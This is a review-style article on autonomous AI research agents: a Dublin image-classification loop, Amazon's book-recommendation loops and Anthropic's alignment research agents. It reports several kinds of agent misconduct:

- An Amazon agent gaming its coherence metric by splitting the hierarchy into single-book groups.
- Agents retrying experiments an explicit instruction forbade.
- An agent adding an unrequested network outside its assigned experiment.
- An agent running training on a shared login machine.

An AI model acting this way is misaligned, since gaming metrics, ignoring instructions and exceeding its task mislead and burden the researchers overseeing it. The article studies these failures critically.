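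*AutoScientists* (2026), a paper on teams of research agents, calls this "champion pollution". To guard against it, the system estimates the standard deviation between runs of identical code, accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, and repeats anything smaller on a second seed. A rough yardstick for ImageNet comes from an experiment by Picard, cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), in which the accuracy of a standard model had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across 50 seeds. If the same held for the agent's model, both changes it kept in phase 3, worth 0.14 and 0.12 points, would have needed a second run.

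With that much noise, the best of 17 changes with no real effect would score about 0.18 points above their average, so luck could account for much of the 0.26 points gained in phase 3. The final model also had 20% more parameters than the one it replaced. Safdar and Saadeldin had validated earlier champions with a longer training run, but they did not do so for this model because they judged the result would not change their conclusions about the agent's behaviour.

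### Why the rule can trap a search

Like autoresearch on a single GPU, the agent searched greedily. Its keep-or-discard rule amounts to hill-climbing, which works well while some single change can improve the model but fails when an improvement needs two changes at once.

Suppose a classifier scores 94.0%. More layers would raise its score, but a deeper network needs a lower learning rate to train properly. The invented figures below show the four combinations of depth and learning rate.

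| | Current learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Current depth** | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| **More layers** | 93.5% | 94.6% |

The agent adds layers, sees 93.5% accuracy and reverts. Later it lowers the learning rate, sees 93.8% and reverts that too. The best design combines both changes, but each one alone lowers accuracy, so the agent won't find it by testing single changes, however accurately it measures them. It would have to make both changes in one experiment, which the one-variable instruction forbids, or keep a worse model for a while, which the keep-or-discard rule forbids. On the speedrun, where no such instruction applied, Fable 5 escaped a plateau by testing pairs of changes.

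Safdar and Saadeldin think their workflow caused most of the agent's caution. Besides setting the rule, they gave the agent one working copy of the code and told it to build on the current champion. The agent never restarted from an earlier branch, even during long plateaus. However, the researchers did not run the loop with a different rule, and other experiments show that greedy search is often hard to beat.

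*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) compared greedy search with simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape this kind of trap. On a small task, writing rules to diagnose breast cancer, greedy search was 1.8% more accurate on average and needed half as many rounds. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks with the same model and tools. Greedy search averaged an improvement of 0.192 on their scale, almost the same as the 0.193 for an elaborate tree search that can return to earlier versions.

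Greedy search's rank varied by task, which the averages don't show. When Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often small changes helped, greedy search ranked first where such gains were common and sixth out of seven where they were rare. (The seventh strategy, which they added themselves, starts greedily and explores several branches once progress stops. It averaged 0.208, a small lead given how much results varied between runs on some tasks.) The Dublin agent's first phase fits this pattern well. The rule worked for 13 experiments, while single changes still helped, then held the agent back over the next 29.

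Agents can also get stuck without such a rule. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) let agents edit and submit programs freely. Eight runs of the same model on the same problem levelled off at scores from 68.3 to 100, and each run mostly kept refining one family of solutions. So changing the rule would probably not have stopped the Dublin agent from staying near its last success.

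### Planning a change of direction and not making it

The clearest example of that habit comes from the end of phase 3. The agent had just made its last successful change, a more efficient "low-rank" form of attention that first compresses the channels into a smaller set. Its next five proposals were all variations on this block, such as using a different degree of compression in each layer, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly wrote during this time that the approach was exhausted. In one entry it called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation.

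The sixth proposal did use a different kind of attention. It crashed on launch, and after the agent fixed the bug, it scored 0.52 points below the champion. Safdar and Saadeldin then ended the programme, so nobody knows whether the agent would have explored further or gone back to the low-rank block.

Models can also fail to act on their own reasoning in much simpler settings. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, repeatedly choose among buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use a standard formula that gives a bonus to buttons it has rarely tried. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of those it had already tried. When they made the model try every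 button once first, its performance came close to the best possible.

That model is old and small, and pressing buttons is very different from designing a classifier. More recently, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents in simple grid worlds often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. These results make the Dublin observation more believable, but they don't explain it. The agent may simply have preferred a small change that it knew would run.

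Safdar and Saadeldin also report that after a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small changes until someone prompted it. The list of experiments doesn't always fit this description. Immediately after the programme's worst failure, a new attention design that lowered the score by 14.72 points, the agent tried another structural change, which became its first success with low-rank attention. It is safer for anyone supervising such a loop to check which changes the agent has actually tested, since it can write about a new direction in its log for days before trying one.

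### Literature access and permission to edit code

The agent changed the model's code much more often in phase 1b than in phase 1. In phase 1, two of its 42 changes (5%) touched the code and the rest altered settings. In phase 1b, 16 of 21 changes (76%) touched the code. The agent also cited at least 24 papers in phase 1b and introduced eight mechanisms that were new to the project, compared with two before. The most useful one attached extra classifiers to the middle layers during training, so that those layers also learned to recognize the pictures. It accounted for 0.74 of the 1.49 points gained in the phase.

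Safdar and Saadeldin call the tools and permissions available to an agent the most important influence on its productivity. Their evidence can't show which of these mattered, because they made three changes at once. They gave the agent access to papers and code repositories, told it that it could change the code, and required it to either cite a source for each idea or label the idea as its own extrapolation. Permission to edit code could by itself increase the number of code edits. The agent had also just spent 29 experiments on settings with little success and might have turned to code anyway. Separating these causes would require several runs from the same model, with literature access only, code editing only, both, and neither.

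It is also uncertain how much more productive the agent became. It kept 38% of its changes in phase 1b, compared with 21% on the plateau, but with so few experiments, luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. One of the larger gains, 0.25 points, came from setting a filter size to 3×3, which had nothing to do with the literature. The agent had tried 5×5 seven hypotheses earlier and rejected it, but the larger filter had probably stayed in the code by mistake after the revert.

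### Three settings that reversed

When the agent moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it kept its old training settings until the researchers told it to retune them. Three of its earlier findings then turned out to be wrong for the new task. They concerned mixup, which trains the model on blends of two pictures; label smoothing, which stops the model from becoming completely certain of an answer; and drop-path, which randomly skips layers during training.

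| Setting | CIFAR-10, 6 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | removing it gained 0.68 points | restoring it gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing | removing it gained 0.13 points | restoring it gained 0.30 |
| Drop-path | removing it gained 0.46 points | removing it lost 0.60 |

All three techniques make it harder for a model to memorize its training pictures. A small model trained on 5,000 pictures of each class, as in CIFAR-10, is much less likely to memorize them than a model almost four times as large trained on only 500 of each. This difference may explain all three reversals, which would make them predictable.

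More than half of the agent's apparent progress in phase 2, 1.07 of 2.03 points, came from restoring Mixup and label smoothing, which it had dropped at the smaller scale. If the agent had kept the old settings, it would have judged every new idea on a badly trained model.

The larger model may not be what reversed the findings, because the dataset and parts of the training procedure changed along with the model size. The two Mixup tests are also not directly comparable, since the agent removed Mixup together with a related technique in phase 1, then restored a mild form of Mixup without the other technique in phase 2. The 0.13 points for label smoothing could be noise.

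Findings seem to hold up better when only the model's size changes. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested changes to language models with 1.2 billion and then 3 billion parameters, using the same training recipe. All seven changes that helped the smaller model also helped the larger one, and the two that clearly hurt the smaller model hurt the larger one too. But their order changed, and the best change at 3 billion parameters had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion. Each result came from one run, so the ranking is very uncertain. A small model may still be good enough for discarding bad ideas, as long as the agent doesn't rely on it to pick the best one.

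*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that researchers have also predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions mostly concern validation loss, which changes smoothly with model size. The paper warns that small experiments alone cannot establish whether a finding will hold at a larger scale, so researchers still have to run some experiments at that scale.

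### What people had to do

Safdar and Saadeldin published a list of their interventions, which is unusually detailed for work of this kind.

| When | What the researchers did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Wrote the research brief and workflow | Set the question, the constraints and the budget |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job | Stopped it from repeatedly checking the queue |
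| Before phase 1b | Gave access to literature, allowed code changes, required sources | Moved the agent from settings to code |
| Before phase 2 | Raised the model size, switched to CIFAR-100, asked for retuning | Led the agent to recheck its old settings |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau | Gave new structures priority over tuning |
| During phase 2 | Required a full reading of the log and introduced a summary written by the agent | Made later proposals more coherent, in the researchers' judgment |
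| Before phase 3 | Asked for bold structural ideas, a novelty check on each one, and offered five example directions | Led the agent to try versions of all five |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet, with short screening runs and longer validation runs | Made experiments slower and the task harder |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the programme | Ended the search around low-rank attention |

Safdar and Saadeldin describe all of these as strategic and say the agent made every tactical decision. That is accurate for individual experiments, but the five example directions strongly influenced what the agent studied. Low-rank attention was one of them, and both changes the agent kept in phase 3 used it. Several of the others had appeared in the original brief, but the agent had ignored them there.

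The list also leaves out some routine work that the paper describes in an appendix. The agent twice tried to train a model on the cluster's shared login machine, so the researchers wrote a script to block this. They wrote another to simplify the queue's status messages after the agent mistook waiting jobs for running ones. When long sessions hit the provider's usage limits, they cut down what the agent had to reread. They also spent one or two hours a day watching for such problems during active phases. If every day of the ten weeks was active, that comes to 70 to 140 hours, compared with about 170 hours that the agent spent working rather than waiting.

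Most of these repairs only need to be made once, and a later project could start with the scripts in place. But recognizing a plateau and deciding what to do about it required judgment each time. A second model might do some of that work, as an automated critic did when it redirected a stalled search on Amazon's book recommendations.

### Proposed remedies

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest several changes to the loop. The agent would periodically have to try a mechanism it had never used, however likely it thought the mechanism was to work. It would maintain a few competing designs in parallel instead of a single best one. The loop would record the dataset, model size and training length at which each finding held, and automatically retest the most important findings when any of these changed. The researchers tested none of these changes and present them as hypotheses drawn from one agent's single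 path through one problem, with no human or alternative workflow for comparison.

Their own phase 3 suggests that instructions might not be enough. The brief already demanded bold structural ideas, and the agent still finished with five variations on one block. Software could enforce the demand. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model normally decides whether to extend the best solution or start a new line of work. If three extensions in a row bring no progress and the model chooses another, the program starts a new line instead. The system reached 84.63% on CIFAR-100 when the model could read the full history and 83.71% when it could read none. That comparison varied only the history, so the effect of the forced change of direction is unknown.

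Parallel designs have better support. Cai and colleagues tested a related method on 13 research and engineering tasks, in runs of up to 107 hours. Four agents start independently, and the best one continues alone. After one third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the program gives a copy of the current files to each of four agents with empty chat histories, and the best of these continues. On a scale where 0 is the worst result on each task and 1 the best, this method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run with the same budget and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs.

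Both parts of the method helped. On the 11 cheaper tasks, a single run averaged 0.45. Copying alone raised the average to 0.57, clearing the history alone raised it to 0.55, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The gain from clearing the history suggests that an agent's earlier reasoning helps keep it near its old ideas. In the Dublin loop, the agent began every session by reading the full log, which prevented repeated mistakes but may also have kept it near its old ideas.

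Cai and colleagues used tasks whose scores don't vary between runs, so the program could safely pick the branch with the highest score. A classifier's accuracy does vary, so choosing among four branches would depend partly on luck unless the loop reran those with the closest results. Cai and colleagues' branches were also temporary, whereas Safdar and Saadeldin propose keeping rival designs for longer.

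Retesting after a change of scale is the easiest of the proposals to try. The Dublin agent rechecked the settings that had reversed in three experiments. On ImageNet, where a full training run could last days, an agent would have to choose carefully which findings to retest. The strongest speedrun agents already retested old failures as their recipes changed, without being told to.

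## Twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) reports more than 220 experiments from two loops that worked on Amazon's book recommendations over twelve weeks. In one loop, a second model detected the agent's plateaus, which the researchers in Dublin had to notice themselves. Both loops followed the design of Karpathy's autoresearch, but separate teams developed them for different problems, and an iteration cost about 760 times as much in one as in the other. Comparing them therefore offers some evidence about which safeguards are worth adding at different costs per iteration.

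### Two systems with different costs

System A finds books to recommend alongside a given book. It gives each book an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, so that books bought by the same customers have similar lists. To score the system, the evaluator takes a book that a customer bought, finds the six books with the most similar embeddings and checks whether the customer's next purchase is among them. Recall@6 is the share of cases in which it is. Six is roughly the number of recommendations a customer sees at once. Engineers had spent four weeks tuning an earlier version by hand and reached a Recall@6 of 3.79%.

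System B sorts books into a hierarchy by giving each one a sequence of codes, somewhat like a shelf mark in a library. Books with the same first code belong to one broad group, and books that also share the second code belong to a narrower group within it. The set of codes available at each level is the codebook. The metric, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in a group are. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average similarities within groups at the first three levels, then

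$$\text{weighted coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

Randomly assigned codes score 0.26, and a version that engineers had tuned for two or three days scored 0.348. The researchers also tracked other properties, such as whether a group's books shared a genre and how many books a typical group contained.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could change | The whole training script | Settings and model architecture |
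| Time per iteration | 9–19 hours, several GPUs | 6–52 minutes, one GPU |
| Cost per iteration | Hundreds of dollars | On the order of dollars |
| Iterations | More than 60 in 6 runs | More than 150 in 15 runs |
| Who redirected a stalled search | A critic model | A person, between runs |

At the midpoints of the two ranges, a System A iteration took about 29 times as long, which explains part of the 760-fold difference in cost. The rest comes from using more GPUs on more expensive machines.

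### Infrastructure faults and forgotten results

About 18% of System A's iterations failed for reasons unrelated to the idea under test, such as crashes and misconfigured hardware. The worst faults didn't cause a crash. In one case, a mistake in the code that divides work among GPUs left a single GPU to encode 70 million texts for more than ten hours. In System B's worst run, 11 consecutive iterations out of 30 failed because the evaluator could not process a batch ten times the usual size within its ten-minute limit. The failures stopped only when a person intervened.

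The agents also retried things that had already failed. When System B trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), the model overfitted. The program file included this result and an instruction not to test it again, but the agent did so at least six times across several runs, reasoning that the context was now different. System A's agent put the same forbidden file operation into its script six times in four iterations, and spent about five iterations on configurations that the researchers had already recorded as failures.

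Chandran and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited context window and the lack of a lasting record of failures. That cannot fully explain the 100-epoch retries, because the ban was in the program file. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in two tuning methods that used a 27-billion-parameter language model. Both methods had the full history of earlier trials, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of GPU memory, compared with 56% for random choices. TPE, a conventional optimizer that builds a statistical model of which settings work, ran out of memory in 11% of its trials.

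The same pattern appears in code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of systems that repeatedly rewrite programs to raise a score. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the run. Some of these reversals may have been sensible, but at that rate the systems spent much of the search retrying code they had already removed.

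Written warnings worked better at Meta. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a loop for recommendation models that can take days to train. After each iteration, the loop adds operational failures and their fixes to a program file for that model, as instructions beginning "DO NOT". Over the first 20 of 31 iterations on one model, repairs for problems such as failed jobs and wrong hardware settings fell from 4.0 to 1.3 per iteration. The rate rose when the team changed the baseline model, then fell to 0.5 over the last six iterations. Meta did not run the same loop without the file, so other causes could explain some of the decline.

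The kind of warning may explain the difference between the two companies. Meta's entries mostly concern things like package versions, and they include an alternative that works. The number of epochs is a research choice, and an agent can easily find a reason to think that a choice that failed before might work now. Sometimes it will be right, as the Dublin agent was when it restored Mixup on a new dataset. Amazon's researchers also moved System B to ten million books partway through the campaign, which could have changed how soon the model overfitted. Recording the conditions under which 100 epochs had failed would have helped the agent decide whether to try again.

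### Stagnation and disregard of cost

Both agents kept making small changes after the gains had run out. In one System B run, the agent tried five times in a row to improve an earlier architecture, and the coherence scores stayed within ±0.008. In another, the agent tried four values of one setting and got results within 0.01 of each other. System A's agent spent five iterations, or two to four days of computing, combining features that had already been compressed to 128 numbers.

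An agent can sometimes change direction without help. After six ideas that had worked on Meta's old baseline failed in a row on the new one, the agent concluded that the new model already captured the signals those ideas added. It then turned to ideas designed for the new baseline, though waiting for six failures before changing direction is slow when training takes days.

Amazon's agents also chose experiments without weighing the likely gain against the compute and time required. System A's agent proposed a graph network, GraphSAGE, without mentioning that it needed far more GPU memory than the baseline. System B's agent spent ten iterations on an additional training objective that barely improved genre purity. There is little evidence that this is a separate category of failure, since a GraphSAGE model that ran out of memory also appears among the infrastructure faults, and the ten iterations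 could equally count as stagnation. Chandran and colleagues also cite a change that cut System B's coherence from 0.562 to 0.503. They treat it as a risk the agent should have considered, but a loop that discards bad changes would lose only one iteration, which takes little compute.

To weigh cost properly, an agent would have to predict how much an experiment will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether five LLMs could do this for 288 changes to models for eight small machine-learning tasks. The best predictions, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variance in the results and had the right direction for 82% of the changes. All five LLMs underestimated the size of large effects. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70%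 of the gain from the best idea.

That is accurate enough to help an agent decide what to test in a 15-hour run. Accuracy may be lower in a real campaign, however, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and the direction is probably harder to predict when every change is a serious attempt at improvement. Amazon's agents also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, older models that may have been worse at such predictions.

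### A higher score and an unusable hierarchy

System B's agent found it could raise coherence by enlarging the codebook. More codes allow smaller groups, whose books tend to be more alike. With 256 codes at each of three levels, for example, there are about 17 million possible sequences. With 1,024 codes there are about a billion, so ten million books spread evenly among them would nearly all be alone at the third level. Something like this happened at Amazon, where the deeper levels broke up into groups of one book, which raised coherence but left a hierarchy nobody could browse.

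This is metric gaming, although the agent broke no rule. The example contradicts Chandran and colleagues' own claim that the agent could not game the metric because it could not edit the evaluator. Protecting the evaluator prevents tampering, but an agent can still exploit a badly chosen metric.

The researchers responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of usable group size. In 15 runs, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and median group size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the three targets inherently conflict, and designed a separate step to process the groups after training. This is plausible because larger groups are usually more varied, but 150 iterations by an agent that often got stuck do not prove that no model could meet all three targets.

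Enlarging the codebook was also one of the changes behind System B's largest gain, from 0.348 to 0.691 in its first phase. Some of the reported 2.1-fold improvement in coherence may therefore come from this enlargement, which the researchers later had to limit.

### Three agents in the loop

System A's loop divides the work among three agents. The Researcher, which runs on Sonnet 4.6, writes a complete new training script from the program file, summaries of recent iterations and the best script so far. The Code Fixer, which runs on Opus 4.6, then rewrites that script to remove faults before the expensive training begins. After training, the loop keeps the new script only if its score beats the best so far by a set margin, a greedy rule like the one in Dublin. The third agent, a critic that also runs on Opus 4.6, steps in only when progress stalls.

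Chandran and colleagues used the more capable model for the Code Fixer and the critic, which they call the Criticizer, because a mistake in either role could waste hours of computing. They also kept the program file in storage that outlasts each training job, so a new run could start with the findings of earlier ones.

In an earlier design, a Reviewer described faults for the Researcher to correct. In one campaign, the Reviewer returned 14 badly formatted messages in a row. The Code Fixer avoids this exchange by correcting the faults itself, and Chandran and colleagues report that they have not lost an iteration to garbled communication between agents since. More roles create more places for communication to fail, and Anthropic found that its alignment research agents worked better with less prescribed structure.

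On its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 faults in a single script. Four could have exhausted the GPU's memory, and three concerned the division of work among GPUs. Others would only have slowed training. Crashes tend to reveal one fault at a time, so the faults could have forced several restarts, but because they were all in one script, the count does not mean that the Code Fixer saved 14 iterations.

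System B has only a Researcher. When a change fails, the loop automatically restores the previous version. In one run, it did this after 4 of 21 iterations because the agent's configurations ran out of memory.

### When a check before the run pays

Chandran and colleagues suggest checking the code first when iterations are expensive and undoing failures afterwards when they are cheap. Let *p* be the share of iterations with a fault that the check would catch, *C* the loss when such a fault gets through, and *K* the cost of the check. The check then pays when

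$$p \times C > K$$

The paper does not report the Code Fixer's cost, so the example below assumes a check costs $2 and takes five minutes. It applies System A's 18% fault rate to both cases, assumes the check catches every fault, and sets the iteration costs at $760 and $1 to match the reported ratio.

| | 15-hour iteration | 30-minute iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the iteration | $760 | $1 |
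| Expected loss without a check | $137 | $0.18 |
| Cost of the check | $2 | $2 |
| Expected time lost without a check | 2.7 hours | 5.4 minutes |
| Time for the check | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The check prevents an expected loss of about 68 times its cost for the 15-hour iteration. It costs more than the whole 30-minute iteration, so it would lose money there even if every script were faulty, though it would take about as much time as it is expected to save. At this fault rate, a $2 check saves money when an iteration costs more than about $11.

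These figures assume that each fault wastes a whole iteration, which is usually too pessimistic. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that failing programs usually crash within seconds. If two thirds of the faults waste only ten minutes and the rest waste the full run, the expected loss for the 15-hour iteration falls from 2.7 hours to 55 minutes, still 11 times as long as the check takes. For the 30-minute iteration it falls to three minutes, so the check takes longer than the time it saves. Most of the check's remaining benefit comes from catching silent faults, such as the job that used one GPU for ten hours.

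A short trial run can catch many quick crashes without a second model, and Meta's loop does one before it submits a training job. Another option is to predict the result. Ko and colleagues trained a small model to predict a program's output from its code, and it was right for 77.9% of new programs. Skipping runs whose outcome the model predicted with confidence saved an agent 30% to 40% of the running time, with broadly similar results. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using predictions to choose what to run reached its solutions six times as fast.

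Amazon could not easily have built a predictor like Ko and colleagues' for System A, because theirs learned from about 500,000 earlier runs on the same 17 tasks and System A produced little more than 60 iterations in total. The predictor's accuracy fell to 53.3% on three tasks left out of its training. Its predictions were weakest for programs that would run out of time, which are among the failures that waste the most computing time.

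### How the critic redirected the search

The critic runs when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five iterations:

$$\frac{\text{best}_i-\text{best}_{i-5}}{\text{best}_{i-5}}<0.08$$

If the best Recall@6 is 5.48%, for instance, the critic runs unless the loop reaches about 5.92% within five iterations. Chandran and colleagues chose the numbers by trial. With a window of three iterations, the critic reacted to noise, and with eight, the loop wasted too much computing before the critic ran. The critic reads the history and writes two to five sentences suggesting a different area to explore. The loop deletes this advice after the next successful change so that it does not keep steering the search.

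The critic gave its most important advice in the sixth run, when the Researcher was combining the compressed features and was stuck at a Recall@6 of 5.48%. The critic wrote that the gap was "an input representation problem" rather than a modeling problem, and told the Researcher to describe each book by the books customers bought with it. The Researcher then built profiles that also included the neighbours of those books. Recall@6 rose to 5.98% in three iterations and eventually to 6.90%.

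A critic that runs only after a bad stretch will often seem to help, because some searches would have recovered anyway. The evidence here goes beyond timing, since the Researcher built what the critic had described. Still, this is one success, and there is no comparable record of any advice from the critic that failed.

Other systems use similar triggers. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), a separate model analyzes recent failures and proposes new tactics when progress slows in all the parallel searches. If a tactic does not help, the system tries another. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a trigger that waits for several stretches without any improvement, and the model that proposes new directions also receives the results of its earlier proposals. Amazon's 8% threshold suits noisy scores better, because a lucky result can raise the best score slightly even when the search has stalled.

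In System B, a person acted as the critic. The agent first raised coherence from 0.348 to 0.691 on its own. The person then moved the agent to ten million books and added genre purity as a goal, after which coherence reached 0.692. Switching to embeddings based only on the books' content lowered the best score to 0.633, and combining content with customer behaviour raised it to 0.735. Chandran and colleagues conclude that agents need outside help to make major changes of direction, but about 89% of the total gain in coherence in System B came before anyone redirected the search.

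### Adjusting settings or editing code

System A's best scores rose in stages as the researchers gave the agent more freedom and added other agents.

| Stage | Best Recall@6 | Relative to hand-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned version | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Researcher alone, settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| Researcher alone, whole script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 |
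| Researcher, Code Fixer and critic | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The agent did no better than the engineers until it could edit the whole script. This fits Pelleriti and colleagues' finding that adjusting settings was the most common kind of edit but changes to a program's architecture or efficiency were more likely to raise the score. Ferreira and colleagues made a controlled comparison on Karpathy's task, with three 24-hour runs per method. Starting from a loss of about 0.991, a 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.9904 when it could change only 14 settings and 0.9814 when it could edit the code.

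The same experiment is a reason to be careful about the 0.98 at Amazon. TPE reached 0.9768 by changing only those 14 settings, marginally better than the 0.9770 that Opus 4.6 achieved by editing code. The language model missed these better settings because it searched only a small region. System A's agent might also have missed better settings.

But a conventional optimizer would have been impractical for System A. TPE made about 317 trials in each 24-hour run, and that many 14-hour iterations would take half a year. On System B, where iterations averaged perhaps half an hour, the same number would take less than a week. Ferreira and colleagues got their best results when a conventional optimizer ran the search and a language model revised 30% of its proposals.

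The later stages in the table are harder to interpret because each started with the findings of the stage before, and the researchers did not run the loop with and without each agent from the same starting point. The 1.45 stage also includes work with the earlier Reviewer. Chandran and colleagues argue that the new agents caused the gains, since the Researcher alone had stalled at 4.17%, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of the additional iterations. A comparison of three runs with the critic and three without, at 12 iterations each, would take 72 iterations, about as many as the whole System A campaign.

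The Code Fixer does not propose new designs, so it presumably helped by letting the Researcher's more complicated designs run properly. That is a plausible explanation for the rise from 1.10 to 1.45, but the table cannot separate this effect from the effect of what the Researcher had learned in the meantime.

### An addition nobody asked for

Midway through the campaign, System A's agent was supposed to be testing a new loss function, the formula that training minimizes. It found in the data statistics that only about 17% of the books had any record of being bought with another book. The hand-tuned version left out the other 83%, so it could never recommend them.

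The agent added a small network that produces an embedding from a book's text when the book has no purchase data. The Code Fixer fixed a bug in how this network ran on several GPUs, and the next index covered 5.8 times as many books. The agent had no instructions to do this from the program file or the researchers.

The addition was not part of the assigned experiment and served a goal that Recall@6 does not measure. Chandran and colleagues say that coverage and recall trade off, so a loop that judged the change only by Recall@6 could easily have discarded it. Most supervisors would want an agent to report such a gap. It is less clear whether the agent should also fix it during another experiment, because changing two things at once makes it harder to tell what the new loss function did.

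Coverage also counts every book that has an embedding, whether or not its recommendations are good. Their quality is especially hard to test for books without purchase data, because the main metric depends on what customers bought.

### How much the campaign gained

The 1.82-fold improvement comes from the final model's best day. Chandran and colleagues tested that model on purchases from 11 dates and got an average of 6.18%, which is 1.63 times the hand-tuned score of 3.79%. The 1.63-fold figure summarizes the gain better, though it assumes the hand-tuned version would also average 3.79% over those dates.

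The 6.90% score was 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If daily scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 11 dates would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Since 6.90% is also the score recorded during the search, the agent may have partly adapted the model to the purchases it used to choose changes, which would be metric overfitting. However, most of the gain remained on the other dates.

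All of these results are offline, meaning they come from past data rather than from customers using the new system. Customers are unlikely to buy a book that the store never shows them, so past purchases partly reflect the old recommendations. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Ekstrand (2026) examines how such biased and sparse records can undermine offline tests. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) needed a large experiment on the shopping site OTTO to find out which offline metrics tracked clicks and sales there. Amazon's researchers say they chose metrics with an established link to online results, and they had begun online trials of both systems.

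Chandran and colleagues also estimate that the loops saved about eight weeks of engineers' work. The total includes the manual work that 220 experiments would have required, but also System A's failed iterations and repeated tests of ideas that had already failed, many of which an engineer might never have run. Eleven failed iterations of 14 hours come to about 150 hours, so if the researchers counted machine hours as working hours, these failures alone would account for nearly four of the eight weeks. The estimate also does not subtract the time people spent building and supervising the loops.

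## Anthropic's alignment research agents: one score, then withheld tests

Amazon's researchers checked their best model on purchases from other dates. Such a check loses its value if the agent has already used the same data to choose its changes. In 2026, Anthropic researchers handled this problem differently in two studies on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents in the April study could query a hidden test without limit, while in the August study the researchers withheld some tests from the agents entirely.

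### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision as the problem for their April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model train a stronger one. Here the weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the stronger student had four billion. The teacher judged which of two chatbot replies was better but was often wrong, so a student that simply copied it would also copy its mistakes. The student had to learn the task without seeing the correct answers.

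The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If A is accuracy on the test questions, then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. With a 20-point gap, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR.

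Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the researchers' code. Still, the agents found several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One of them, with a PGR of 0.75, identifies training examples that the student represents similarly. When the teacher gives similar examples the same label, that label is more likely to be right, so the method trains mainly on these examples and drops half the data.

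### Different starting points

Each of the nine agents had its own workspace but could read the others' findings on a forum and copy their code. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as trying tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine without such directions soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions.

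To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result. If *pᵢ* is the share of agents working in family *i*, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 3.17 bits, the maximum for a team of nine, when each agent works in a different family. If six work on self-training, two on combining models and one on distillation, it is 1.22 bits. If all nine work in one family, it is zero. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions and stayed higher in the team with directions.

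According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team without directions scored a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score. Each result comes from a single team, so luck may account for part of the difference between 0.69 and 0.97.

The forum may have encouraged the agents to converge, but agents also get stuck without one, as they did in Cai and colleagues' eight independent runs. Those runs settled in five separate regions of a map that places similar programs close together. Independent agents therefore explore more as a group, even though each one explores little.

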